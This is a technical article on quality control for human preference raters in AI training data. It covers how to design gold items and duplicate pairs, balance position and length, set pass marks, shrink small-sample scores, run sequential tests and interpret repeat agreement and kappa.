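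A preference team can set quotas so that gold items match the mix of tasks in each rater's queue. If half of a rater's queue is writing help, 30% is factual questions and 20% is code, then 20 gold items should include ten on writing, six factual questions and four on code. The quotas should be set separately for each rater, since a programmer may see only code. Without quotas, most gold items will probably be factual questions, because their answers are easiest to defend. Gold responses should also be about as long as ordinary ones. If ordinary responses run to 600 words and gold responses to 80, a rater who skims long texts will still pass.

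Difficulty is harder to match. Scale AI lets customers tag each evaluation task with a topic and a difficulty, such as a hard task about finding licence plates at night, so that its software can serve a balanced mix. According to Scale AI's *Rapid Quality*, accuracy on the evaluation tasks clusters around 70–80% in most healthy projects. If it clusters around 90% but audits find worse work, the company suggests adding harder tasks.

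This advice does not transfer well to preferences. An accuracy of 75% may mean that the plate is hard to see in a licence-plate task, but it may mean only that the comparison is close in a preference pair. Scale AI also tells customers to expect better quality on ordinary work than on its evaluation tasks, because the evaluation tasks tend to be harder. Preference gold is usually clearer than ordinary work, so a team should expect worse quality on ordinary work than on gold.

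### Balancing left and right

People tend to favour whichever option comes first. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey about AI regulation, respondents choosing between two proposals picked the first one 55.8% of the time. This did not distort the main estimates because the researchers had balanced the proposals' features across the two positions.

Gold items need the same precaution. If the correct response is on the left in 14 of 20 gold items, someone who always clicks left scores 70%. With ten on each side, that rater scores 50%, the same as someone who guesses. Tossing a coin for each item isn't quite enough, because about one rater in 17 would still see the correct response on the left in 14 or more items. Software can instead put the correct response on the left in exactly half of each rater's gold items, in random order. It should record which response is correct,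 rather than which side it is on, so that the answer key stays correct when the sides change.

Gold items should also be balanced for length, so that the longer response is correct about half the time. A rater who always picks the longer one will then score no better than by guessing.

### Which pairs to repeat

Liu, Wang and colleagues choose duplicates at random from the pairs a rater has already judged. Repeat agreement on these pairs therefore estimates the rater's consistency across all their work, including the close comparisons that gold items leave out.

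A random draw may contain few of the pairs the team most wants to check. A careful rater has little reason to reverse a choice they called "significantly better", so reversals there are more suspicious than reversals of "marginally better". To get enough of both, a team can repeat ten strong and ten slight preferences each week, but it must then weight the results by how common each kind is in the rater's ordinary work to estimate the overall rate. If 60% of a rater's ordinary judgements are slight, and the rater makes the same choice again on 70% of slight pairs and 90% of strong ones, overall repeat agreement is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 90% = 78%, rather than the 80% a simple average would give.

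The rater's own grades are a weak basis for this sorting. Someone who calls every response "marginally better" leaves the strong group empty, and a careless rater's strong grades mean little. Using other people's grades, if the project has them, avoids the problem. The team should give every rater the same mix of strong and close pairs, because a rater who gets more close pairs will look less consistent.

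### The gap between showings

If a duplicate appears too soon after the original, the rater may remember the first choice. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues controlled for this in their study of crowdsourced ratings of machine translation. Each batch of 100 translations contained ten exact repeats, ten deliberately damaged copies and ten human reference translations. At least 40 other judgements separated each of these from the translation it was paired with.

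A minimum gap is necessary because random placement often puts the two showings of a duplicate close together. If both fall at random among 400 comparisons, there is a 19% chance that fewer than 40 others separate them.

A gap of 40 items may still be too short for preference ratings. The translation workers rated one text at a time on an unnumbered slider, and an exact slider position is harder to remember than which response won a comparison. At five minutes each, 40 comparisons take 3 hours 20 minutes, and a rater who read a condolence note in the morning may well remember it that afternoon.

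If the gap between the two showings is long, the guidelines may change in the meantime. Suppose a team adds a rule against padding. A rater who first chose the padded response and now chooses the concise one is following instructions, but the score counts the change as an inconsistency. The team should store the version of the guidelines with every judgement and leave out duplicates shown before and after a relevant change. A rater's standards may also shift with experience, even if the guidelines stay the same.

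A gap of about a week between duplicates is a reasonable starting point for five-minute comparisons. Some teams may want to test two gaps, such as one day and three weeks. But if agreement is lower after three weeks, raters' standards could have changed or their memory of the first rating could have faded, and the duplicates alone can't show which.

### Whether to swap the responses

Suppose the short condolence note is on the left and the warm one on the right. A rater who always clicks left picks the short note. If the duplicate keeps the same order, they pick it again and look consistent. If the duplicate swaps the responses, they pick the warm note and appear to have changed their mind. Over many duplicates, this rater's repeat agreement is 100% with the order kept and 0% with the order swapped, though they click left every time.

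| Rater | Order kept | Order swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Always clicks left | 100% | 0% |
| Flips a coin every time | 50% | 50% |
| Reads carefully and never wavers | 100% | 100% |
| Clicks left without reading 20% of the time, otherwise never wavers | 84% | 80% |

The last row assumes that the response this rater prefers is equally likely to start on either side. If the order is kept and the preferred response is on the left, the rater always agrees with their earlier choice. If it is on the right, they agree only when they read both times or neither time, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, so the average is 84%. If the order is swapped, the rater always picks the preferred response when it is on the left and picks it 80% of the time when it is on the right, so they agree with their earlier choice 80% of the time.

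Swapping therefore exposes an extreme position bias but barely reveals a mild one. Counting left-hand choices over all ordinary work is a better test for mild bias and requires no extra ratings. If the software places responses on random sides, the rater in the last row will choose the left one about 240 times in 400. An unbiased rater will choose it about 200 times, and seldom fewer than 180 or more than 220.

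Swapping the response order in every duplicate is simplest. If a team swaps only half of them, it should report the two halves separately, because the rater who always clicks left would have a combined score of 50%, the same as a rater who chooses at random. The software must compare the chosen responses, because comparing the buttons clicked on swapped duplicates would score the always-left rater as perfectly consistent and the careful rater as perfectly inconsistent.

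### What a design costs

A rater who makes 400 judgements a week at five minutes each works 33 hours 20 minutes. If 5% of the queue is gold and 5% is duplicates, 40 of those judgements are for monitoring and take 3 hours 20 minutes. For 50 raters, that comes to about 167 hours a week.

At 20 gold items a week, the team needs five weeks to collect 100 gold results per rater. With a one-week gap, the first duplicates appear in the second week, so collecting 100 duplicate results takes six weeks. Whether 100 is enough depends on how precise the score has to be. Halving the gold share would save 50 minutes per rater each week, but collecting 100 gold results would then take ten weeks.

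A team can shorten the wait by using more gold items at the start. If 10% of the queue is gold for the first two weeks and 5% after that, each rater reaches 100 results in three weeks. This adds 40 judgements per rater, or 3 hours 20 minutes of work, during the period when the team knows least about the rater.

Projects that collect several judgements on each pair can score annotators on some gold items without adding work. Potato can promote an ordinary item to gold once at least three annotators have judged it and agree. It then scores later annotators who reach the item in their normal queue. Unanimity among three people is a weak standard for preferences, and annotators who join late see more promoted items than early ones. Potato therefore also reports each annotator's score on the original gold set alone.

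A specially planted gold item adds little to the training data, because the team already has an answer for it. A duplicate adds a second usable label from the same rater. If the two choices match, the team can trust the label more, though a second person's judgement would be stronger evidence. If they conflict, the team can count each choice as half a vote or drop the pair, to avoid training on an uncertain preference as if it were firm.

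## Estimating a rater's accuracy from gold items

Suppose a rater has matched 16 of their first 20 gold items, a gold accuracy of 80%. The team wants to know the rater's true accuracy, which is the share the rater would match over an endless supply of similar items. Twenty items are a small sample, so a rater with a true accuracy of 70% or 90% could easily have matched 16 too.

### How uncertain a score is

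A confidence interval puts a range around the score. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, includes every true accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising. For a score p̂ on n items, its two ends are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 16 out of 20, this gives about 58% to 92%. If a team calculates such intervals for many raters, about 95% of the intervals will contain the rater's true accuracy.

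| Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 320 of 400 | 76% to 84% |

Quadrupling the number of gold items roughly halves the width of the interval. A simpler textbook formula, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for very accurate raters. For a rater who scores 20 out of 20, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that 20 items are enough to establish perfect accuracy. The Wilson interval for the same score runs from 84% to 100%.

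Small samples make rankings of raters misleading. If 200 raters all have a true accuracy of 85% and each judges 20 gold items, about eight will get all 20 right and about one will get 12 or fewer right. A manager who saw only the scores might promote the eight and dismiss the one, even though all 200 are equally accurate.

The formula assumes that a rater's errors on different items are independent. If the misses all come from one bad afternoon or one misread guideline, the 20 items contain less information than 20 independent ones would, and the interval should be wider.

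### Pass marks and false alarms

A pass mark turns an uncertain score into a pass-or-fail decision. Suppose a team requires 7 correct answers out of 10 gold items. A rater with a true accuracy of 85% will fail 5% of the time by chance, so 200 such raters will produce about ten false alarms per round. Such a rater who takes the test every week has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten weeks.

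The same mark also passes many careless raters. A rater who would match 85% of items with full care, but guesses on half of them, has a true accuracy of 67.5% (half of 85% plus half of 50%) and passes about 58% of the time. Raising the mark to 8 fails more of these raters, but it also fails 18% of the careful ones.

| Gold items | Pass mark | Careful rater (85%) fails | Half-guesser (67.5%) passes |
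|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 5% | 58% |
| 10 | 8 | 18% | 32% |
| 20 | 15 | 7% | 33% |
| 50 | 38 | 3% | 13% |
| 100 | 77 | 1% | 2.5% |

The chance that a rater who fails the test is careless also depends on how many raters are careless overall. If 20 of the 200 raters are half-guessers, about eight of them will fail the 7-out-of-10 test, along with about nine of the 180 careful raters, so more than half of the raters who fail are careful.

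False alarms waste work. Jin, Carman and colleagues (2018), in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, note that platforms typically discard everything a removed worker has done and have other workers redo it. If one item in 20 is gold, a rater who has answered ten gold items has also judged 190 ordinary comparisons. Ten false alarms would therefore throw away 1,900 judgements, or about 158 hours of work at five minutes each.

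### Pooling several weeks

The simplest remedy is to wait for more results. At 20 gold items a week, a rater has 100 results after five weeks, and a pass mark of 77 would then fail few careful raters and pass few half-guessers. The team should reset the mark as the sample grows, because the original 70% would almost never fail a careful rater but would still pass about a third of half-guessers.

Pooling is slow to reveal a sudden decline. If a rater works at 85% accuracy for four weeks and then starts guessing on half the items, their expected total after the fifth week is 81.5 out of 100, and they will pass about nine times in ten. A team can add a weekly alarm for very low scores. Set at 11 or fewer out of 20, it would catch three-quarters of raters who guess on everything and wrongly flag a careful rater about once in 750 weeks. It would catch only about one in six of those who guess on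 half the items, so the team still needs the pooled score to detect them.

### Shrinking small samples towards the average

A rater who gets 7 of 10 gold items right has the same score as one who gets 70 of 100 right, but the evidence that the second rater is weak is much stronger. Shrinkage accounts for this by mixing each rater's score with the group average, which gets more weight when the rater has few results.

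A common way to do this is the beta-binomial model. It assumes that raters' true accuracies follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The estimate for one rater is

(a + items matched) / (a + b + items judged)

In effect, every rater starts with *a* imaginary matches and *b* imaginary misses. If *a* is 17 and *b* is 3, a new rater's estimated accuracy starts at the group average of 17/20, or 85%.

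| Result | Raw score | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 20/25 = 80% |
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 24/30 = 80% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 87/120 = 72.5% |

The team can estimate a and b from its own records. Suppose the raters have judged 50 gold items each, and their scores average 85% with a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. Variances add, so the true accuracies have a standard deviation of about √(9.2² − 4.9²) = 7.8 points. A beta distribution with that mean and standard deviation has a + b = 0.85 × 0.15/0.078² − 1, which is about 20. If raters differed more, a + b would be smaller, and each rater's own results would count for more.

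*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong et al., 2026) estimated the reliability of the 227 annotators in the MultiPref dataset. Most scored between 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a long tail scored below 0.4. That tail consisted mainly of people who had labelled very few items, so dismissing the lowest scorers would have mostly removed annotators with little data, who were not necessarily the worst. These scores came from comparing annotators with one another, not from gold items, but a score based on few gold items is unreliable too.

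Shrinkage doesn't change the ranking of raters who have all judged the same number of items, and requiring a shrunken estimate of 80% after ten items is the same as requiring 7 matches out of 10. It can also overestimate the accuracy of raters who aren't trying at all, if they form a separate group. A rater who matches 5 of their first 10 items gets an estimate of 73%, but a coin-flipper is about 29 times as likely to produce that result as a rater with a true accuracy of 85%. If one rater in 20 is a coin-flipper and the rest are at 85%, the chance that this rater is a coin-flipper is about 60%. That probability is more useful than an estimated average when deciding whether to dismiss a rater.

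### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

A fixed-length test uses as many gold items on an obvious case as on a doubtful one. A sequential test updates the evidence after every gold item and stops as soon as there is enough to decide. The classic version is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. To tell a rater with 85% accuracy from one with 67.5% accuracy, it works as follows.

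1. Start a running ratio at 1. It measures how much better the rater's results fit an accuracy of 67.5% than an accuracy of 85%.
2. After each match, multiply the ratio by 0.675/0.85, or 0.79. After each miss, multiply it by 0.325/0.15, or 2.17.
3. If the ratio reaches 19, flag the rater. If it falls to 1/19, clear the rater. Otherwise, wait for the next gold item.

The number 19 is 0.95/0.05, which keeps each kind of error to about 5%. Four misses in a row are enough to flag a rater, and 13 matches in a row to clear one. By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 33 items on average for the careful rater and 28 for the half-guesser. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 60. Raters whose accuracy lies between the two values take longer, about 49 items on average at 77%. A few will need far more, so the team should set a maximum number of items.

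Each time a rater is checked against a fixed pass mark, they have another chance of failing by bad luck, which is how a 5% error rate grew to 40% in ten weeks. Wald's sequential test avoids this problem because its thresholds allow for repeated checks.

The same method can reduce the number of votes a team needs to screen candidate gold items. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) extends it to decide which worker to ask about an item next and when to stop.

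A rater who has passed may still become careless later. *Self-Improving Crowdsourcing* (Bragg, 2018) describes software that chooses, at every step, whether to give a worker an ordinary question, give them a test question or replace them. The software assumes that each worker is either skilled or unskilled, keeps a running probability of each, and allows for the chance that a diligent worker lapses after any question. Bragg calls the industry's rule of 10–20% gold items arbitrary, because the right share depends on how many workers are poor and how much is already known about each one.

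In experiments on three sets of real answers from Mechanical Turk, the adaptive method produced up to 111% more reward, a score that combines the amount of work done with its accuracy, than common fixed policies. The gain depended on the workforce. On two of the datasets, the least accurate workers left on their own after a few questions, so testing of any kind added little. The questions also had known answers. For preference raters, who may stay for months, the safest lesson is to test newcomers heavily, test proven raters less, and never stop testing altogether.

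### Adjusting for difficulty

Two raters with the same score may have judged gold items of different difficulty. Suppose good raters match the gold label on 95% of a team's easy items and 70% of its hard ones. Rater A judges 15 easy items and 5 hard ones, and rater B judges 5 easy and 15 hard. A good rater would match, on average, 17.75 of A's items (15 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.70) but only 15.25 of B's. If both match 16, A is 1.75 items below the average for a good rater and B is 0.75 above it.

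This correction requires a reliable pass rate for each item, which a new item doesn't have. A team can start with the average pass rate for items of that type and update it as results come in. The team should exclude the rater under review from the calculation, and should audit a hard item before using its difficulty to excuse anyone's misses.

Some statistical methods estimate raters' accuracy and the items' true answers together. Huang and colleagues use a version of Dawid and Skene's 1979 model, which needs several people's votes on each pair but no gold items. The model infers the probable true preference for each pair from the votes, then estimates how often each annotator reports each answer given that preference, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Because it has no difficulty value for individual pairs, it assumes that an annotator errs at the same rate on all pairs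 with the same true preference, whether one response is slightly better or far better. The researchers' claim that the method avoids unfairly penalising annotators who receive many ambiguous pairs is therefore only partly true.

### How many checked items theory requires

Liu, Wang and colleagues derive a minimum for checks on ordinary pairs. An inspector has to distinguish a rater at or below one commitment level, such as 80%, from a rater at a higher target, such as 100%. The inspector can penalise a good rater or pass a bad one. Whatever rule the inspector uses, the two error rates must add up to at least

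½ × exp(−nD)

where n is the number of pairs checked and D measures how different the two raters' answers look on an average pair. If most pairs are close, D is tiny and n has to be large.

This minimum gives the earlier figure of 100 to 500 judgements for the PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback datasets. Skywork's dataset needed far fewer. These figures are approximate because the researchers had to estimate what share of people would prefer each response, using reward models or scores from people and GPT-4.

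A calculation with their formula shows that far fewer pairs are needed when the pairs are clearer. If every pair splits people 70 to 30, a fully careful rater picks the majority's response 70% of the time, and a rater with 80% commitment picks it 66% of the time. Bringing the minimum total error down to 10% then takes about 430 pairs. If every pair splits people 95 to 5, the rates are 95% and 86%, and reaching the same 10% error takes about 28 pairs.

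A pass mark needs more gold items than the theoretical minimum. To keep each of the two errors to 5%, a team that counts matches would need nearly 1,500 of the 70/30 pairs or about 110 of the 95/5 pairs. The second number is close to what Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend, which is a few tens of gold items, or up to a hundred. Telling apart 80% and 90% commitment would take more pairs.

Liu, Steyvers and Ihler studied a different question in 2013: how to divide a fixed workload between control items, which have known answers, and target items, whose answers the customer wants to learn. In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, they assume that each worker's estimates are off by a constant personal bias plus random noise. The customer measures the bias on the control items, subtracts it from the worker's other answers and averages the results over workers. If each worker judges ℓ items in total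 and k of them are controls, the average squared error is proportional to

(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

More controls measure the bias better, which reduces the numerator, but they leave fewer target items in the denominator. The best number of controls, k, is approximately √ℓ, so a worker who judges 400 items should get about 20 controls, or 5%, and a worker who judges 100 should get about 10. The exact number matters little, since using 10 or 40 controls instead of 20 would raise the error at 400 items by only 2% or 3%. If workers also differ in how noisy they are, the best number rises to about √(3ℓ), or 35 controls in 400 items.

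If the customer also estimates workers' biases from the target items, by comparing workers with one another, the best number of controls is instead about ℓ/√N, where N is the total number of target items. With 10,000 targets, a worker who judges 400 items would need only four controls. This reduction depends on having the right model. In simulations where workers were biased but the analysis assumed they were not, this method needed controls to make up almost half of the workload and still did worse than scoring workers on controls alone.

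The researchers derived these rules for numerical estimates and tested them on guesses of product prices and of point differences in American football games. Preference choices, by contrast, have no numerical bias to subtract. The researchers also aimed to improve the pooled answers, not to decide whether to keep a worker. The square-root rule gives about 20 gold items for 400 comparisons, but 20 results are too few to judge one person, as the 16-out-of-20 example showed.

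### From gold accuracy to accuracy on ordinary work

Using more gold items gives a more precise estimate of a rater's accuracy on gold items, but that accuracy can differ widely from the rater's accuracy on ordinary work. The gap grows as the gold items get easier.

The attention model described earlier shows how this happens. In that model, a rater's attention level multiplies the difference between two responses' scores. Suppose the scores in ordinary pairs differ by one point, and the team can choose gold items whose scores differ by more.

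| Score difference | Full attention | Half attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary pairs) | 73% | 62% |
| 2 (fairly hard gold) | 88% | 73% |
| 4 (easy gold) | 98% | 88% |
| 6 (very easy gold) | 99.8% | 95% |

The half-attentive rater's accuracy is 11 points higher on gold items than on ordinary work when the gold items are fairly hard, and 33 points higher when they are very easy. Easy items also shrink the measured difference between raters from 15 points to less than five. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014), a study of crowdsourced labels, found the same pattern in practice. Good workers did significantly better than poor ones on harder tasks, but there was very little difference between them on easy tasks.

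Liu, Cai and colleagues compared natural-looking gold items with instructed checks in an experiment that gives some figures for how people's results on checks relate to their other work. They recruited 90 people through Prolific, a platform for finding study participants, and assigned 45 to each kind of check. Each person chose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were checks, and earned a bonus for getting both checks right.

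| Type of check | Accuracy on other pairs, both checks right | Accuracy on other pairs, at least one check wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-looking gold items | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The natural-looking items separated the groups by 11 points and the other kind by 7, but with so few people in each condition, that difference could be due to chance. People who missed a gold item still got about four in five of the other pairs right, so most of them were evidently reading. People who passed both got about 8% of the other pairs wrong, even though those pairs were fairly clear too. Two checks per person are also too few to sort people reliably.

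A team has to use ordinary items to measure how well its raters do on ordinary work. It could draw a few hundred pairs at random from the queue, have a large panel judge each one, and compare each rater's choices with the panel's, allowing for the fact that even careful raters disagree on close pairs. This is too expensive to do for every rater every week, but doing it once for a sample of raters would show whether those with high gold accuracy also do better on the rest of the queue.

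## Calculating what repeat agreement means

Repeat agreement is harder to interpret than gold accuracy because a rater can make a mistake at either showing. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who judged the same pairs again three days later chose the same response on 51 of 75, or 68%. A simple model puts the share of unreliable choices below the 32% of pairs on which their answers changed.

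### From repeat agreement to an error rate

Suppose a rater has a settled view of every pair, and each judgement departs from that view with probability q, independently of the other showing. The two answers match if both follow the settled view, which has probability (1 − q)², or if both depart from it, which has probability q². Repeat agreement is therefore

s = (1 − q)² + q² = 1 − 2q(1 − q)

Solving for q gives

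q = (1 − √(2s − 1))/2

For s = 68%, 2s − 1 is 0.36 and its square root is 0.6. This makes q 20%, so the rater departs from their own view on one judgement in five.

| Departure rate q | Repeat agreement s |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 90.5% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 30% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% |

The expected agreement rate s can't be lower than 50%, because 2s − 1 equals (1 − 2q)², and a square can't be negative. A rater who picks at random has a q of 50% and an expected rate of exactly 50%. An observed rate can still fall below 50% by luck. Over 20 duplicates, this happens to a rater who picks at random about 41% of the time. A rate far below 50% over many duplicates means the two answers are not independent, as when a rater always clicks left and the software swaps the responses' positions.

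Small samples make q very uncertain. If a rater repeats 68 of 100 choices, the Wilson interval for s runs from 58% to 76%, so q could be between about 14% and 30%.

The formula also requires q to be the same for every pair. If a rater instead always gives the same answer on 36% of pairs and picks either response with equal probability on the other 64%, repeat agreement is again 68%, but the average departure rate is 32%. If q can vary from pair to pair between 0% and 50%, a repeat agreement of 68% is compatible with any average departure rate from 20% to 32%.

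### Carelessness and indecision

Liu, Wang and colleagues use a model with two separate reasons for a mismatch. The rater judges a pair with care with probability η, the commitment level, and otherwise picks at random both times. Even a careful rater may waver. With probability δ (delta), their two careful answers are unrelated and match only half the time. Otherwise the answers are the same, so a careful rater's answers match with probability 1 − δ/2. Combining the careless and careful cases gives

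s = (1 − η)/2 + η(1 − δ/2) = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

A repeat agreement of 68% requires η(1 − δ) to be 0.36, and many combinations satisfy that.

| Commitment level η | Indecision δ | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 68% |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 68% |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 68% |
| 0.36 | 0 | 68% |

A fully careful rater who is often undecided can have the same repeat agreement as one who is careful 36% of the time and never wavers. A team would want to keep the first and retrain or replace the second, but it can't distinguish them with duplicates, however many it uses.

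Another assumption of the model is that a rater who is careful at the first showing is also careful at the second. Attention may well vary over the week between showings. If it varies independently, η² replaces η in the formula, and a rater whose careful answers never change reaches 68% agreement by being careful 60% of the time.

Gold items can supply the missing number. On very clear items, as in the earlier example, a gold accuracy of 90% implies that η is 0.8. With a repeat agreement of 68%, δ is then 0.55. Carelessness accounts for 10 of the 32 percentage points of mismatches, and indecision for the other 22. The calculation assumes that the rater takes equal care over gold items and ordinary work. If they skim ordinary pairs more than gold items, the calculation will count some of their carelessness as indecision.

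In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) consider whether inattention explains the inconsistent ratings they found. They report that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and are consistent on unambiguous items. This is evidence that inattention isn't the whole explanation, but an annotator can pass a few obvious checks and still skim the other items.

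### Comparing duplicates with expert checks

The formula for duplicates has the same form as the one for expert checks, (1 + cη)/2, but with 1 − δ in place of c. Here c measures how strongly the rater and expert lean the same way. Liu, Wang and colleagues conclude that estimating η takes fewer items with duplicates than with expert checks whenever 1 − δ is larger than the average c. On close comparisons c is small, so duplicates have the advantage if raters are fairly steady.

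Their formula for the information in each item is k²/(1 − k²η²), where k is either c or 1 − δ. The table shows how many items a team needs, by this formula, to estimate η with a standard error of five percentage points for a rater whose η is 0.8.

| Check | k | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates, δ = 0.02 | 0.98 | 160 |
| Duplicates, δ = 0.20 | 0.80 | 370 |
| Duplicates, δ = 0.64 | 0.36 | 2,800 |
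| Expert, pairs that split people 95 to 5 | 0.81 | 350 |
| Expert, pairs that split people 70 to 30 | 0.16 | 15,400 |

Liu, Wang and colleagues set δ at 0.02 in their simulations of bonus schemes and tried values up to 0.20. If careful raters repeat only 68% of their choices, δ is 0.64. At that value, duplicates still require far fewer items than an expert checking 70/30 pairs, but eight times as many as an expert checking 95/5 pairs.

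These numbers also depend on the team knowing δ. Suppose the team assumes δ is 0.20 when it is really 0.40. A rater with an η of 0.8 will repeat 74% of their choices, and the team will estimate their η at 0.6. Adding more duplicates will only make the team more confident in this wrong estimate.

Duplicates also avoid penalizing raters for their tastes. A rater who likes terse answers may often disagree with an expert who likes detail, but has no reason to change their own judgment when they see the same item again. This matters if people's tastes are stable. In a case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), disagreement between labellers came largely from lasting differences between individuals and between particular pairs of people, and much less from random noise.

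Duplicates tolerate stable misunderstandings just as readily, as in Ghafouri and colleagues' example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative".

### Close pairs flip more often

Liu, Wang and colleagues use a single δ for all pairs, and they say an advantage of duplicates is that the result doesn't depend on how evenly people split. This is doubtful. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same side again on 34 of 46 pairs where they had first called one response "much better", but on 17 of 29 where they had first called it "slightly better". If everyone was careful, those rates imply a δ of 0.52 and 0.83. The samples are small, so the gap could be chance, but it fits a well-established pattern in economics. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* reports that people are less consistent the closer they are to indifference.

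The assumption also fits poorly with the rest of the model, in which a careful rater picks the first response with probability p, the share of people who prefer it. If the same p governed one person's repeated answers, they would match with probability p² + (1 − p)², and 1 − δ would be 4(p − ½)². For a 70/30 pair that is 0.16, the same as c for an expert with the same preferences, so duplicates would have no advantage. The argument for duplicates therefore depends on one person's repeated answers agreeing more often than different people's answers do. They probably do, since part of a 70/30 split reflects differences in taste, but how much more often will vary from pair to pair.

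If δ varies between pairs but a rater is equally careful on all of them, the formula still works with the average δ. The variation becomes a problem when a team compares raters who do different work. For example, two raters may both have an η of 0.9. If one mostly judges clear factual questions, with an average δ of 0.2, their repeat agreement will be 86%. If the other judges poems and condolence notes, with an average δ of 0.6, theirs will be 68%. Using the same pass mark for both would penalise the second rater for the work they were assigned.

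### What pushes the rate up or down

| Influence | Effect on repeat agreement |
|---|---|
| Remembering the first answer | Raises it |
| Tiredness that leads to random choices | Lowers it |
| Clicking one side without reading | Higher than for random clicking if the order stays the same, lower if it changes |
| New guidelines or shifting standards | Lowers it |
| Adding a tie option | Usually lowers it |
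| Leaving out duplicates with a tie | Usually raises it |

Memory can raise measured repeat agreement substantially. If a rater with a true repeat agreement of 68% remembers and copies a quarter of their answers, the measured rate is 76%, and the estimate of q falls from 20% to 14%. Repeating an item many times can also raise agreement without improving judgement. *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn, 2024) found that people's choices grew steadier with repetition but no closer to the option with the best average payoff.

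The effect of tiredness is harder to predict because some tired raters guess and others keep pressing the same button. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) measured repeated pressing by the average length of runs of identical labels. For its three annotators, the average rose from about 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in later batches. In a two-way comparison with responses on random sides, a careful rater's runs of left or right clicks should average about two, so a much higher average is a warning sign.

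Position bias in preference data can be mild. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators preferred the second response over the first by a margin of 5.1 percentage points, though stronger models may have written more of the second responses. If the whole gap came from a few raters who always chose the second response without reading, average repeat agreement would be about five points higher with the order kept than with it swapped. If those unread choices were instead scattered at random over everyone's work, the difference would be only about 0.3 points. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation study, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the options swapped and found human verdicts over 90% consistent on average, which makes a strong position bias unlikely there.

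Changes in standards tend to shift answers in one direction, while random slips go both ways. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, used this difference to test for drift. On hidden repeats, one annotator changed a label to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, and the other changed to it twice and never away. Neither pattern is evidence of drift, but so few changes could reveal only severe drift. A preference team can count how many reversals favour the shorter response. If 10 of 12 do, random slips would produce a split at least that lopsided only about 4% of the time.

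A tie option changes how much repeat agreement to expect from random clicking. With five options, one of them "about the same", a person who clicks at random will choose a given side again only 40% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a scale of this form, so the 50% floor doesn't strictly apply to its 68%. Leaving out duplicates with a tie would make raters look steadier, because ties cluster in close comparisons and the duplicates removed would mostly be hard cases. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 21.1% between closely matched models in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous AI models.

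### When to correct for chance

Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement beyond chance:

κ = (s − e)/(1 − e)

Here e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. With two options and randomly labelled responses, e is 50% and kappa is 2s − 1, so a repeat agreement of 68% gives a kappa of 0.36. In this case kappa ranks raters in the same order as the raw rate, and it can't separate carelessness from indecision either, because it equals η(1 − δ). For such projects the raw rate is easier to explain.

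Kappa becomes useful when raters can declare a tie, because chance agreement then depends on how often each rater does so. If a rater chooses ties with probability t and splits the rest evenly between the two options, chance agreement e is t² + (1 − t)²/2. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, which puts e at 50% and 34% for the two extremes. If the annotators at those extremes each repeated 70% of their answers, their kappas would be 0.40 and 0.54. Someone who declares a tie 90% of the time would repeat about 82% of their answers by chance, so a repeat rate of 82% would give them a kappa of about 0.

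The correction for chance can also be too harsh. Suppose response A always comes from a newer model, and a rater picks it 80% of the time. Chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, so if the rater repeats 68% of their choices, their kappa is zero, even if the newer model is better on nearly every pair. Randomly assigning the labels A and B within each pair before the calculation avoids this.

For graded scales, a team should also look at the size of each change. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale and gave the same overall rating on only 16 of 24 repeats (67%). But the average change across all 24 was 0.33 points, so each of the eight changed ratings moved by one point. Weighted kappa suits data like this because it gives partial credit when two ratings are close.

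### Circular preferences

A team can also test consistency without showing any pair twice. If a rater prefers A to B and B to C, they should prefer A to C. This property is called transitivity, and a rater who prefers C to A violates it. In *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, Amidei (2020) proposes checking transitivity instead of repeating items, because repetition costs money and gives tired or distracted annotators more chances to make mistakes.

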